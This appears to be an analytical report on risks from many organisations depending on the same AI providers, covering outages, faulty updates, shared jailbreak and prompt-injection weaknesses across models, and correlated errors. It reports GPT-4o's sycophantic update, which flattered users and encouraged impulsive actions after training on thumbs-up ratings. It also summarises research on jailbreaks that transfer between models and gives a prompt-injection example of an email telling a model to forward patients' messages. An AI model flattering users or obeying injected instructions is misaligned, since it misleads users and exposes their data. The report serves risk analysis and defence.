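dbaplus Community's *Why Did Cloudflare's Global Outage Happen on Nov 18 2025?* lists ChatGPT among the services that went down, along with X and Spotify. A hospital that switched from ChatGPT to a rival model would have gained nothing if the rival also relied on Cloudflare.

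On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages, which *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) called unusual. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) attributes ChatGPT's outage to a routing error at OpenAI, Claude's to an infrastructure problem at Anthropic, and Grok's to an outage at SpaceXAI's computing centre in Memphis.

SpaceXAI apologised to "impacted compute partners", so other companies were using the Memphis centre. But Xinhua found no public confirmation that the three outages had a common cause, and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* leaves open whether they were a coincidence. Users leaving one failing service could also have overloaded another, although no cause in Xinhua's report involves a surge of users.

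The tracking site Downdetector received more than 340,000 user reports about ChatGPT that day, the most in over a year, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. Such counts are a rough guide at best. A fault on 1 December affected only usage reports for API customers, yet more than 80% of the complaints were about ChatGPT, according to International Business Times' *Is ChatGPT Down?*

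### When the answers change

Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip and sells access through its own service, Amazon and Google. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three bugs in the company's serving software that lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and September 2025.

The first bug sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. It began on 5 August, affecting 0.8% of requests to Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread traffic between servers made the problem much worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. Some users were affected more than others because once a conversation had reached a wrong server, its later messages usually went there too.

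The second bug occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third affected how Claude chose its next token, a word or part of a word. The model gives each possible token a probability, and the software used a shortcut to find the most likely ones, but the shortcut sometimes dropped the most likely token. A workaround had hidden this fault since December 2024. Engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem.

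Users began complaining in early August, but the investigation that found the bugs did not begin until late that month. Anthropic's tests had missed them, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The complaints were also confusing because the symptoms differed between platforms. On Amazon's service, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, about one-ninetieth of the peak on Anthropic's service. Buying the same model through another company can therefore protect a customer from some serving faults.

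An update can also change how a hosted model behaves. In April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. During training, the company scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the influence of the main score, which had limited flattery.

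The new version did well in OpenAI's automated tests, none of which measured flattery. The company then gave it to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response. It did not announce the update because it expected the change to be subtle. The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

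Changing a model's standing instructions can also cause a fault. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to its programming tool, Claude Code, to keep final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. Several weeks of tests had found no harm. After users complained, a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop on one measure, and Anthropic removed the instruction four days after adding it. The change did not affect programs that used the models through the API, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

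### When the provider withdraws the model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, it received a US government order barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. The government had learned of a way to get round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes the decision on the grounds that other public models could find the same software flaws. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

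Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after about 18 days, though customers using it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that a new filter blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless programming requests. Blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8, and the user is told. A company that had tested its software with Fable 5 in June would have needed to retest it in July.

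The suspension probably did less harm than its length suggests, because customers had had only three days to build on the model. Hospitals that had used a model for two years would have far more to replace if a government suspended it. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the settlement as a fragile truce, so another suspension could happen.

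A provider can also restrict a model for commercial reasons. Anthropic planned to remove Fable 5 from its ordinary subscriptions a week after the model returned and to charge for it separately, but postponed the change after complaints, according to Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026).

Providers also retire old models to free machines for new ones. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then restored it for paying users after protests. Providers normally give notice, but it may be too short, for example if a hospital needs three months to test a replacement and gets two months' notice.

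### Comparison with CrowdStrike

| Incident | How long it lasted | Known reach | Who repaired it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | 78 minutes to withdraw the file, then hours or days for most machines | 8.5 million Windows machines | Mostly customers, on each machine |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | About five days | ChatGPT, with 500 million weekly users | OpenAI |
| OpenAI outage, June 2025 | 15 hours 24 minutes | Up to 35% of ChatGPT requests and 25% of API requests | OpenAI |
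| Claude serving bugs, August–September 2025 | About six weeks | Up to 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in an hour | Anthropic |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | About 3 hours for most traffic, nearly 6 in all | Most of Cloudflare's core traffic | Cloudflare |
| Fable 5 suspension, June 2026 | About 18 days, longer on other companies' clouds | All users | Anthropic, once the government lifted its order |

When a hosted model fails, a hospital's own computers keep running, so staff can still open patients' records and nobody has to visit each machine to repair it. Many requests to the model may also succeed. At the worst point of the June 2025 outage, about 65% of ChatGPT requests still worked. If each attempt had failed independently, about 4% of users who tried three times would have failed every time (0.35³), although real errors tend to cluster.

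Central repair can be slow. OpenAI took far longer to restore its servers in June 2025 than CrowdStrike took to withdraw its file, because OpenAI's engineers had to reinstall software on many machines. A hospital that depends on a hosted model cannot speed up the repair.

Much less information is available about how AI outages affect hospitals, airlines and other essential services than about how the CrowdStrike outage affected them. OpenAI's account of the June 2025 outage and Cloudflare's of November 2025 report errors and repair times, but mention no hospital, bank or public service that had to stop work.

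The OECD runs a monitor that uses AI to classify incidents. Its entry *Global ChatGPT Outage Disrupts Service Worldwide* (2026) counts an outage on 19 July as an AI incident because it disrupted "critical digital workflows", based on just over 250 complaints. Another entry, *Global Outage Disrupts OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Services* (2026), finds that an outage on 25 July caused no harm as the monitor defines it. Neither entry is an official OECD view or based on a survey of the organisations that lost the service.

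A provider can see that a request failed, but not whether a nurse was waiting for the answer. Providers' records therefore cannot rule out that a model failure has already stopped essential services in several sectors. Researchers could learn more by asking the same group of hospitals, banks and public agencies after each large outage which tasks stopped and for how long.

### Fixed versions, staged rollouts and manual work

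Many providers let API customers specify a fixed version of a model, so that a new release does not change the answers their programs receive. This gives a hospital, for example, time to test the new version on old cases before switching. But fixing the version would not have prevented Anthropic's serving bugs, since the affected customers were already getting the model they had asked for. It also doesn't help once the provider withdraws or retires that version.

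A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can keep the same version for as long as it likes. But it has to maintain the machines, and it may have outages more often than OpenAI does.

Staged rollout is less effective at catching a drop in quality than a crash. Suppose a model normally gets 5% of answers wrong and a bug makes it get another 0.8% wrong. In a trial of 1,000 answers, the provider would expect about 58 wrong answers instead of 50. That number would vary by about 7 either way by chance, so the bug would be easy to miss. In a trial of 100,000 answers, the increase would be more than ten times the normal variation, but somebody would have to judge whether each answer was right.

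OpenAI was measuring the wrong thing in its trial of the GPT-4o update, so a larger trial would not have helped. The small group of users liked the flattering version, and a group ten times larger probably would have too. The expert testers gave a better warning, and OpenAI has since promised to let such concerns block a release. Anthropic's usual process already included releases to small groups, and the company has promised longer trials and gradual rollouts for any change that might make Claude Code less capable.

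Manual work is a good fallback for short outages. Suppose a hospital produces 300 letters a day with a model and its staff can write 100 a day without one. A one-day outage leaves a backlog of 200 letters, but an 18-day suspension leaves 3,600, so the hospital needs another model for long suspensions.

### When everyone calls the second supplier

A hospital can set its program to send requests to a second provider when the first fails. This works if few others do the same. Suppose provider A handles 60,000 requests a minute, and provider B handles 40,000 but has enough machines for 50,000. If A fails, B can take 10,000 more requests a minute, or one-sixth of A's traffic.

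If half of A's traffic moves to B, B receives 70,000 requests a minute but can answer only 50,000, leaving 20,000 (29%) unanswered. If B drops the same share of every customer's requests, its own customers lose more than 11,000 requests a minute, although neither they nor B did anything wrong.

Programs usually try again when a request fails, which makes things worse. Suppose each program makes up to three attempts, and let *f* be the chance that an attempt fails. A request goes unanswered only if all three attempts fail, and B can still answer just 50,000 of every 70,000 requests, so:

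*f*³ = 1 − 50,000/70,000 ≈ 0.286, which gives *f* ≈ 0.66

B then receives 70,000 × (1 + *f* + *f*²), or about 146,000 attempts a minute, almost three times what it can handle. The retries do not reduce the share of unanswered requests, which is still 29%. This calculation also assumes that rejecting a request uses none of B's capacity. If it uses some, B will answer fewer than 50,000 a minute.

Smaller mistakes have caused overloads. OpenAI (2026) reports that on 14 July 2026, a routing change concentrated ChatGPT's web traffic on too few machines, and users had trouble loading ChatGPT for about 40 minutes. During Cloudflare's outage, a backlog of logins and retries overwhelmed its customer dashboard after engineers had fixed the original fault. Both overloads happened within one company, but customers could also overload a second provider if they all switched to it.

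Programs can reduce the load by waiting longer after each failed attempt, and B can serve urgent requests first. Customers can also pay B to reserve capacity for them. To absorb half of A's traffic, B would need 40% more capacity, enough for 70,000 requests instead of 50,000, and the extra machines would be idle most of the time. If a hospital has a contract with B but no reserved capacity, its fallback may fail during an outage at A.

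A second supplier does not help when both go down at once. Cursor, a programming tool that uses models from several companies, attributed its problems on 3 September 2026 to simultaneous trouble with Claude and Grok. Even when the second model is available, it may make many of the same mistakes as the first, so it is a better safeguard against outages than against wrong answers.

### Oversight of shared suppliers

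Financial regulators have gone further than most in supervising suppliers that many firms share. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers and to plan how they would leave any that support critical functions. These duties also cover AI services.

DORA also lets European supervisors designate a supplier as critical to the financial sector and inspect it directly. Their first list, in November 2025, had 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but no specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. A bank could therefore get the same model from a supervised cloud company or from a developer that was not on the list. Inspecting the cloud company might reveal weak backup systems but would be less likely to reveal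 how the developer tests changes to the model's behaviour.

Britain has a similar regime for critical third parties, with rules that took effect in January 2025. Once the Treasury designates a supplier, regulators can require it to test its resilience and report serious incidents. The law does not exclude AI companies, but in January 2026 a committee of MPs complained that the Treasury had not yet designated any suppliers.

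The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally but has no power over suppliers, warned in November 2024 that dependence on a few AI providers could make the financial system more vulnerable. In October 2025 it reported that regulators still lacked much of the data they needed to monitor this dependence.

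## Security weaknesses shared by many AI models

Outages and faulty updates are accidents, but people also make AI models fail on purpose. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users sometimes find wording, called a jailbreak, that gets an answer anyway. In a prompt injection, a third party puts instructions in text that the model reads. Suppose a hospital uses a model to sort patients' emails, and a stranger sends an email telling the model to forward patients' messages to him. The model may forward them.

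Programmers solved a similar problem in databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form and the database runs it. Programmers prevent this by keeping typed text separate from commands. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a post by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a language model has no such separation. It receives the hospital's instructions and the stranger's email as one stretch of text and predicts what comes next. The agency therefore thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection.

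Log4Shell also arose because a program treated untrusted text as an instruction. Apache could remove the feature responsible, but the developer of a language model cannot simply remove its ability to follow written instructions, because that ability is most of what makes the model useful.

### Why one input can work on several models

Developers train their models on similar text and use similar methods to teach them to refuse harmful requests. Many also use distillation, training a new model on the answers of an existing one. The new model can pick up the existing model's weaknesses along with its abilities.

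In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) gave 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families the same 10,329 inputs designed to get past safeguards. They also measured how alike the models were internally. A model turns each prompt into a list of numbers, and prompts that it treats as similar get similar numbers. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, the researchers found the 100 other prompts with the most similar numbers in each model, then measured how much these sets overlapped between models.

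When two models were very similar, an input's strength against one was always a good guide to whether it would work on the other. This was also true of some less similar pairs, so low similarity does not guarantee safety.

The researchers then trained three "student" models on the answers other "teacher" models gave to harmless requests. This made the students more like their teachers, and jailbreaks developed on a student worked better on its teacher. A developer therefore cannot prevent shared weaknesses just by removing harmful examples from the teacher's answers.

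Some attacks do not transfer between models. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports that, among models that accept both text and images, text jailbreaks transfer well but image jailbreaks do not. The paper's explanation is that two models can give the same answers while representing information differently internally. An attack that depends on one model's internal representations will usually fail on the other.

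Models from different developers can still share many weak spots. *Manifold of Failure* (2026) compares the weak spots of three Anthropic models, one from Meta and one from Mistral. For each pair, it divides the number of weak spots the two models share by the number found in at least one of them. The highest overlap, 0.69, was between Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3. The lowest, 0.48, was between two Anthropic models, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 3.5. Five models are too few to establish a pattern, but a hospital that buys its second model from another company should not assume that the two have different weak spots.

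### How many attacks does it take to break a pool of models?

*Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure for a whole pool of models. The measure is the smallest number of different inputs that together break a chosen share of the models, divided by the number of models in the pool. A low value means that a few inputs are enough to break that share, which the paper calls a vulnerability monoculture.

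Suppose six hospitals use six different models, A to F, and only three inputs work:

| Input | Models it breaks |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D |
| 2 | A, B, E |
| 3 | C, D, F |

Inputs 2 and 3 together break all six models, so the measure is 2/6, or 0.33. An attacker needs only input 1 to break four of the six, which gives 1/6, or 0.17. If every input broke just one model, the attacker would need six inputs to break them all, and the measure would be 1. Testing the models one at a time would not reveal this difference, because every model can be broken in both cases.

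In practice, the smallest number is hard to find because there are too many possible inputs and combinations. As a shortcut, the researchers searched for an input that broke as many models as possible, set those models aside and repeated the search on the rest. In the example, this method would choose input 1 first and then need both of the others, for a total of three inputs instead of two. The reported numbers are therefore upper limits, and a real pool may take fewer inputs to break.

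The researchers first tried the measure on 20 small programs that recognise handwritten digits. After they trained all 20 on one teacher's labels, it took fewer inputs to break 85% of the pool, although the individual programs were about as easy to attack as before.

They then trained two pools of language models on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, and afterwards on outputs from Anthropic's Claude Opus. For 100 harmful requests, they estimated how many inputs an attacker would need to make every model in the pool comply:

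| Pool | Original models | After DeepSeek-R1 outputs | After Claude outputs as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models (five Qwen, one Llama) | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| Eight models from five developers | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |

Both pools became easier to break, but the experiment does not establish that sharing a teacher was the reason. Many kinds of further training can weaken a model's safeguards, and Angell and colleagues added examples of refusals to their training data to avoid this. The measure also falls when a single hard-to-break model gets weaker. If the search cannot break one of six models, the pool scores 1, equivalent to six inputs. If training makes that model breakable with its own input, and two inputs break the other five, the number of inputs falls to three, although the models share no more weaknesses than before.

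A third pool, of ten small models, provides some evidence that sharing matters. The number of inputs needed to break 85% of the pool fell by 15.0%, while the robustness of the individual models fell by only 5.3%. A better test would be to train a second copy of each pool for just as long, but with a different teacher for every model.

It is also unclear how far the results apply to hosted models. The pools contained only open-weight models, and the search behind these figures used each model's probabilities for possible next tokens, which the provider of a hosted model may not reveal. The paper reports the same trend for another search that used only the models' written answers. According to the paper's appendix, the original models in the pool of six had no safety training, so there were few safeguards to break. The paper is inconsistent about whether the Claude outputs came from Opus 4.5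 or 4.6.

### Repairing weights and repairing code

A weakness in a model is harder to repair than Log4Shell at almost every step:

| Step | Log4Shell | Weakness in a model |
|---|---|---|
| Find the cause | A lookup feature in one part of Log4j | Usually spread through billions of weights |
| Repair it | Remove the feature | Retrain the model, or filter what goes in and out |
| Check the repair | Confirm that the lookup no longer happens | Test many inputs, though never all of them |
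| Find old copies | Scan for the file and its version | Recognise exact copies, but perhaps not adapted ones |
| Deal with side effects | Change any program that needed the lookup | Retest everything the model is used for |

Apache needed several attempts to fix Log4j, but each time its developers could identify the faulty code. Retraining an AI model changes many weights at once, and nobody can read the new weights to confirm that the weakness is gone.

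Testing provides only partial reassurance. If a retrained model resists 10,000 randomly chosen attacks of one kind, its developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.03% of such attacks work. But attackers don't choose at random, and they need only one that works. A mathematical proof that no such attack works would be better, but Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues point out that checking a neural network for inputs that defeat it is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case.

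A filter has similar limits and, like the one Anthropic added to Fable 5, may also block harmless requests. If each variation of an attack has an independent 1% chance of getting through a filter, an attacker who tries 300 variations has a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The filter is still useful because the failed attempts give the provider time to notice the attacker and close the account.

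### Hosted models and downloaded copies

The provider of a hosted model can install a filter or restore an older version for all its customers within hours or days, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o. But a hasty repair can spread a new fault just as quickly.

The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but people who have downloaded the old one must replace it themselves, and many may not. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) found that people downloaded Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2, both released in 2024, more than 500 million times in 2025.

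Alibaba's Qwen is now the most downloaded open-weight model family. The Next Web's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model, by a smaller margin* reports that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, counted 2.045 billion Qwen downloads in 2026, up to mid-August. It also counted 151,448 derivatives, models that others made by adapting Qwen. Alibaba claims more than 3 billion downloads in six months and over 300,000 derivatives (Fortune, 2026). Part of the gap may come from other sites, including Alibaba's own, which Hugging Face does not count.

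According to Hugging Face, Qwen had nearly five times as many downloads as Google's models, which had 418 million. But downloads are a poor measure of use, as they are for Log4j.

The number of derivatives is a better measure of how hard a recall would be. It is almost nine times the number of Java packages that depended on the faulty part of Log4j, which was roughly 17,000. The comparison exaggerates the reach of any single weakness, because Alibaba has released more than 460 models and a derivative may come from any of them. But the number is growing fast, and Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's estimate of 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day, which adds up to about 40,000 in the first seven months of 2026.

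Derivatives are also harder to repair than programs that use Log4j. A developer can often replace an old library by changing a version number. A company that has trained Qwen on its own letters would have to repeat the training on the corrected model and then test the result. If it started from someone else's derivative, it might have to wait for that person to do the same.

### Would an inventory of AI components help?

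During Log4Shell, software inventories were too incomplete and inconsistent to be of much use. Several governments now want similar inventories for AI. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published guidance on their minimum contents. Under the guidance, an inventory should list the models in a system, the data used to train them, the equipment they run on and their security measures. It should also include each model's lineage, including any model it was distilled from, and a link to known vulnerabilities.

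Complete inventories would let a hospital find every product that uses Qwen, and might reveal that its main product and its fallback contain the same model. But an inventory can't establish that a model derived from Qwen has the same weakness as the original. Someone would have to test each derived model, because further training may have removed the weakness or made it worse.

Matching models to known weaknesses is also difficult. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) warns that vulnerability databases often rely on names and version numbers, which may differ between suppliers. It recommends using a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. A hash reliably identifies an exact copy, but any further training changes the weights and therefore the hash. A hospital that uses a hosted model cannot calculate the hash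 because it never receives the weights.

*AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) examined SPDX and CycloneDX, the two formats most used for software inventories. As of October 2025, neither had dedicated fields for add-ons that change a model's behaviour, compression of its weights, or the results of tests on the running model. The G7 group's voluntary guidance leaves out how much a system can do without human approval, which the group had considered including. The group also warns that an inventory is not sufficient unless organisations connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners.

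Many developers don't publish the information that an inventory needs. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used an automatic tool to create inventories for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The average inventory scored 54 out of 100 for completeness. Only 39% named any training data, 17% described the model's technical limitations and 10% included an assessment of safety risks.

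Some of the information may be missing only because the tool failed to extract it. The tool found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models, which is hard to believe because describing intended use is one of the main purposes of the documents it processed. Even so, the gaps are worst in the information needed to trace a shared weakness.

The 200 most downloaded models on Hugging Face account for 49.6% of all downloads from the site (Hugging Face, 2026). Keeping good records for those models, and for the models developers build from them, would be a sensible first step and could cover a lot of use.

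### From a shared weakness to real attacks

Log4Shell affected a huge number of products, yet the Cyber Safety Review Board found less exploitation than many experts had predicted. A weakness shared by many AI models may also cause less harm than its reach suggests, because the damage depends on what each model can do. A successful attack on a model that only drafts letters for a doctor to read and sign may produce nothing worse than a strange letter, but it could cause a serious breach if the model can also send patients' records outside the hospital.

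Organisations can therefore limit the damage without repairing the model. According to The Record, the NCSC advises managing prompt injection through careful design and operation, which may mean restricting what the model is used for. The hospital in the first example could let its model label emails but not forward them, though staff would then have to do the forwarding.

Exploitation of Log4Shell may have appeared low partly because of poor reporting, and the same problem could be worse for AI models. A jailbreak may leave no trace except a conversation that nobody reads. The provider of a hosted model can search any records it keeps for a known attack, but no one can search the records of every downloaded copy of an open-weight model.

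## One model giving many users the same wrong answer

A wrong answer from an AI model usually looks like a right one, so it is harder to notice than a crashed computer. If a model copies the wrong dose from a patient's notes into a discharge letter, the letter still reads well and the software reports no error. The nearest precedent is the Sheffield laboratory's Y2K fault. Only one hospital used that program for Down's screening, whereas thousands of organisations may use the same AI model.

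### What it takes to notice a wrong answer

People can recognise a wrong answer only if they have a right one to compare it with. For the discharge letter, the right dose is in the patient's notes. For many other decisions, nobody learns the right answer. A bank finds out when a customer it accepted fails to repay, but not when a customer it refused would have repaid. An employer that wrongly rejects an applicant doesn't find out how well she would have done the job.

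Someone also has to make the comparison. If a model gets 2% of a hospital's letters wrong and a clerk checks 50 letters a month, she will find one mistake a month on average and none in 36% of months (0.98⁵⁰). When she finds one, she will probably correct it and move on.

A second model can check far more letters than a clerk, but it will miss mistakes that it would have made itself. Kim and colleagues had one model mark other models' answers to multiple-choice questions. The marking model overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because it accepted a wrong answer whenever it had chosen the same one. It also marked down more accurate models, because it rejected their right answers to questions it had got wrong.

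People may find mistakes without realising that the mistakes share a source. If a model confuses two drugs with similar names, a hospital, an insurer and a pharmacy may each correct one case without telling the others. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) point out in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* that a company often cannot see what others decided about the same person, and that no company is responsible for the overall pattern. If 100 hospitals each checked 50 letters and pooled the results, they would have about 100 mistakes to compare, enough to show whether one kind kept recurring. People noticed the problem with OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update within days without such pooling, but users could see the flattery for themselves.

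### Why users of one model do not all fail together

Organisations that share a model use it for different tasks, so a model that confuses two drugs may mislead hospitals and insurers but will hardly affect a bank. Even two hospitals with the same task may get different answers, because one may give the model an up-to-date drug list along with the notes, and the other may tell it to leave the dose blank if it is unsure.

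Experiments that give every model the same prompt can make answers look more alike than they would be in practice, where prompts vary. One well-known experiment asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and found that nearly all the answers fell into two groups. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) repeated the test with 15 newer models and 11 additional topics, and attributed much of the measured similarity to the shared prompt. Both experiments concern creative writing, where no answer is wrong, so they provide little evidence about how often models make the same errors.

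Users can also get different answers to the same question because most models choose each word partly at random. Suppose ten hospitals ask a question that the model gets wrong 30% of the time. The chance that all ten get a wrong answer is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. But if the model gets the question wrong 99% of the time, the chance is about 90%. Random sampling therefore makes it unlikely that every user gets a wrong answer when the model errs only some of the time, but it does almost nothing when the model errs consistently.

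### The same average with a different harm

Suppose 100 employers use one model to screen the same 1,000 qualified applicants, and the model wrongly rejects 2% of them at each employer. The errors may be random, or they may always affect the same kind of applicant, such as people who trained abroad.

| | Scattered errors | Errors that always hit the same kind of applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rejections at each employer | 20 | 20 |
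| Wrong rejections in total | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Wrong rejections per applicant | About 2 for everyone | 100 for 20 people, none for the other 980 |
| Chance that all five employers wrongly reject someone who applies to five | About 3 in a billion | 1 in 50 |

The error rate is the same in both columns, so no employer could tell from its own figures which situation it was in. But errors that always hit the same people do much more harm, because most people need only one job. Someone with two wrong rejections can apply elsewhere, while the 20 people in the last column would be rejected everywhere. If half of the errors were scattered and half always hit the same people, as in the beta-factor model with β = 0.5, ten applicants would still be rejected everywhere.

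*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) describes one way that errors can become concentrated on the same people. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 has an unusual but good qualification. A training sample of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including nobody like that (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Every model trained on the sample may then reject such applicants, because nothing in the data shows that they are qualified. Retraining on the same data with different random settings will not help much. A sample of 5,000 would reduce the chance of missing the group to 0.7%.

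### When two firms share a better ranking

In the example above, sharing a model leaves the average error unchanged. But *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that sharing can make the average decision worse, even when the shared algorithm is more accurate than the human judgement it replaces.

In their main model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each candidate has a true value that the firms cannot see. A firm can ask its own recruiter to rank the candidates or use an algorithm's ranking. The recruiters make independent mistakes. The algorithm makes fewer but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

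Suppose there are three candidates, worth 200, 100 and 0 to a firm. In one of the paper's ranking models, every pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor. If the factor is 2 for the recruiters and 2.15 for the algorithm, a recruiter puts the best candidate first 57.1% of the time and the algorithm does so 59.5% of the time. The firms can then expect to hire people of the following average value:

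| What the firms use | Average value of the person hired |
|---|---|
| Both use their own recruiters | 124.1 each |
| Only one uses the algorithm | 127.2 for that firm, 123.0 for the other |
| Both use the algorithm | 123.3 each |

A firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does. Switching from a recruiter to the algorithm raises the firm's average from 124.1 to 127.2 if its rival uses a recruiter, and from 123.0 to 123.3 if its rival uses the algorithm. Both firms therefore switch, and each averages 123.3 instead of the 124.1 it would have averaged if neither had switched.

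The firm that chooses second bears the loss. If it uses the same ranking as its rival, it has to take the algorithm's second choice. An independent ranking may help it identify the best candidate if the first firm mistakenly passed them over. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a committee that has to hire two people. It may do better to hire its first choice, then meet again the next day and rank the remaining candidates afresh.

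The proof requires that, when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate in each ranking is on average better than the second. It also requires that the firm choosing second does better when its rival has used a less accurate ranking. Under these conditions, however accurate the recruiters are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will choose even though sharing it leaves them worse off overall. This happens only when the algorithm is not much more accurate than the recruiters. In the example, sharing stops doing harm once the algorithm ranks the best candidate first more than about 60.5% of the time.

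The conditions do not always hold. In another standard ranking model, sharing makes no difference, and in one simulation with 15 candidates, the second firm did better with its rival's ranking than with an equally accurate independent one. The losses in the paper's examples are small. One is about 4%, and in an example with three firms, each firm's result falls from 0.552 to 0.551.

Later theory is fairly reassuring. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) measures the loss in a closely related model and concludes that it is "not that bad". *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that a shared ranking can be at least as accurate as separate ones if it combines the same information. Its simulations include firms that share the average of their separate estimates. This suggests that the harm comes from throwing away independent opinions, which firms would do if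 they replaced their recruiters with a single AI model.

### Do the same people fail everywhere?

In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Bommasani, Creel and colleagues tested whether models that share components fail the same people. They divided the share of people whom every model failed by the share expected if the models failed independently. A result above 1 means failures coincide more often than chance would predict.

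In one set of experiments, researchers used credit and census records to train models for different tasks, such as predicting whether someone had a job or whether they had health insurance. All the models learned from the same people's records in one arrangement, while each learned from a separate random sample of the same source in the other. Sharing records generally made the models' failures coincide more, although their error rates were nearly identical in both arrangements. In some cases, the separate samples produced just as much overlap.

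The results for foundation models were mixed. The researchers trained some models from scratch on photographs of celebrities and adapted others from CLIP, a foundation model for images. The models trained from scratch failed on the same people more often than the adapted ones, the opposite of what the researchers expected. They suggest that CLIP's much broader training data prevented the adapted models from learning the quirks of the celebrity photographs. Models built on the same foundation model had the most failures in common when developers left its weights unchanged and trained only a small addition.

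Toups and colleagues studied commercial services using 11 sets of images, recordings and texts, with three services for each set. In every set, all three services failed together more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. In one set of 2,000 recordings of spoken commands, the services got 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2% wrong. With independent errors, all three would have failed on 2.7% of the recordings, but they all failed on 12.9%.

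Improving one service did little for the people to whom all three had given wrong results. Cases that all three had gotten wrong made up 27% of the errors a service could have corrected, but only 10% of those it did correct.

This doesn't establish that shared components were the cause, because the companies did not reveal how they built their services. The services may have failed together because some cases are hard. Toups and colleagues also compared two AI models with two dermatologists on 656 images of skin lesions, and the dermatologists' errors coincided more than the models' did. On images that both dermatologists got right, the models failed together about as often as chance would predict. But difficulty alone would have to be extreme to explain the commercial services' results, with about a quarter of the cases roughly three and a half times as hard as average.

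The best evidence from real decisions is in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which uses records of 4.2 million job applications to 156 employers that used the same supplier, pymetrics, between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games, and pymetrics used the results to recommend or reject them. It usually built a separate model for each position, but the models relied on many of the same games.

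Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% received no recommendation. The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average, so ten independent decisions at that rate would leave only about 0.02% of people without a recommendation (0.418¹⁰). This comparison is rough because rejection rates differed between positions and people who apply to ten jobs may be unusual. The researchers calculate that applicants would need to apply to 25 positions to have less than a 0.1% chance of being rejected by all of them, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

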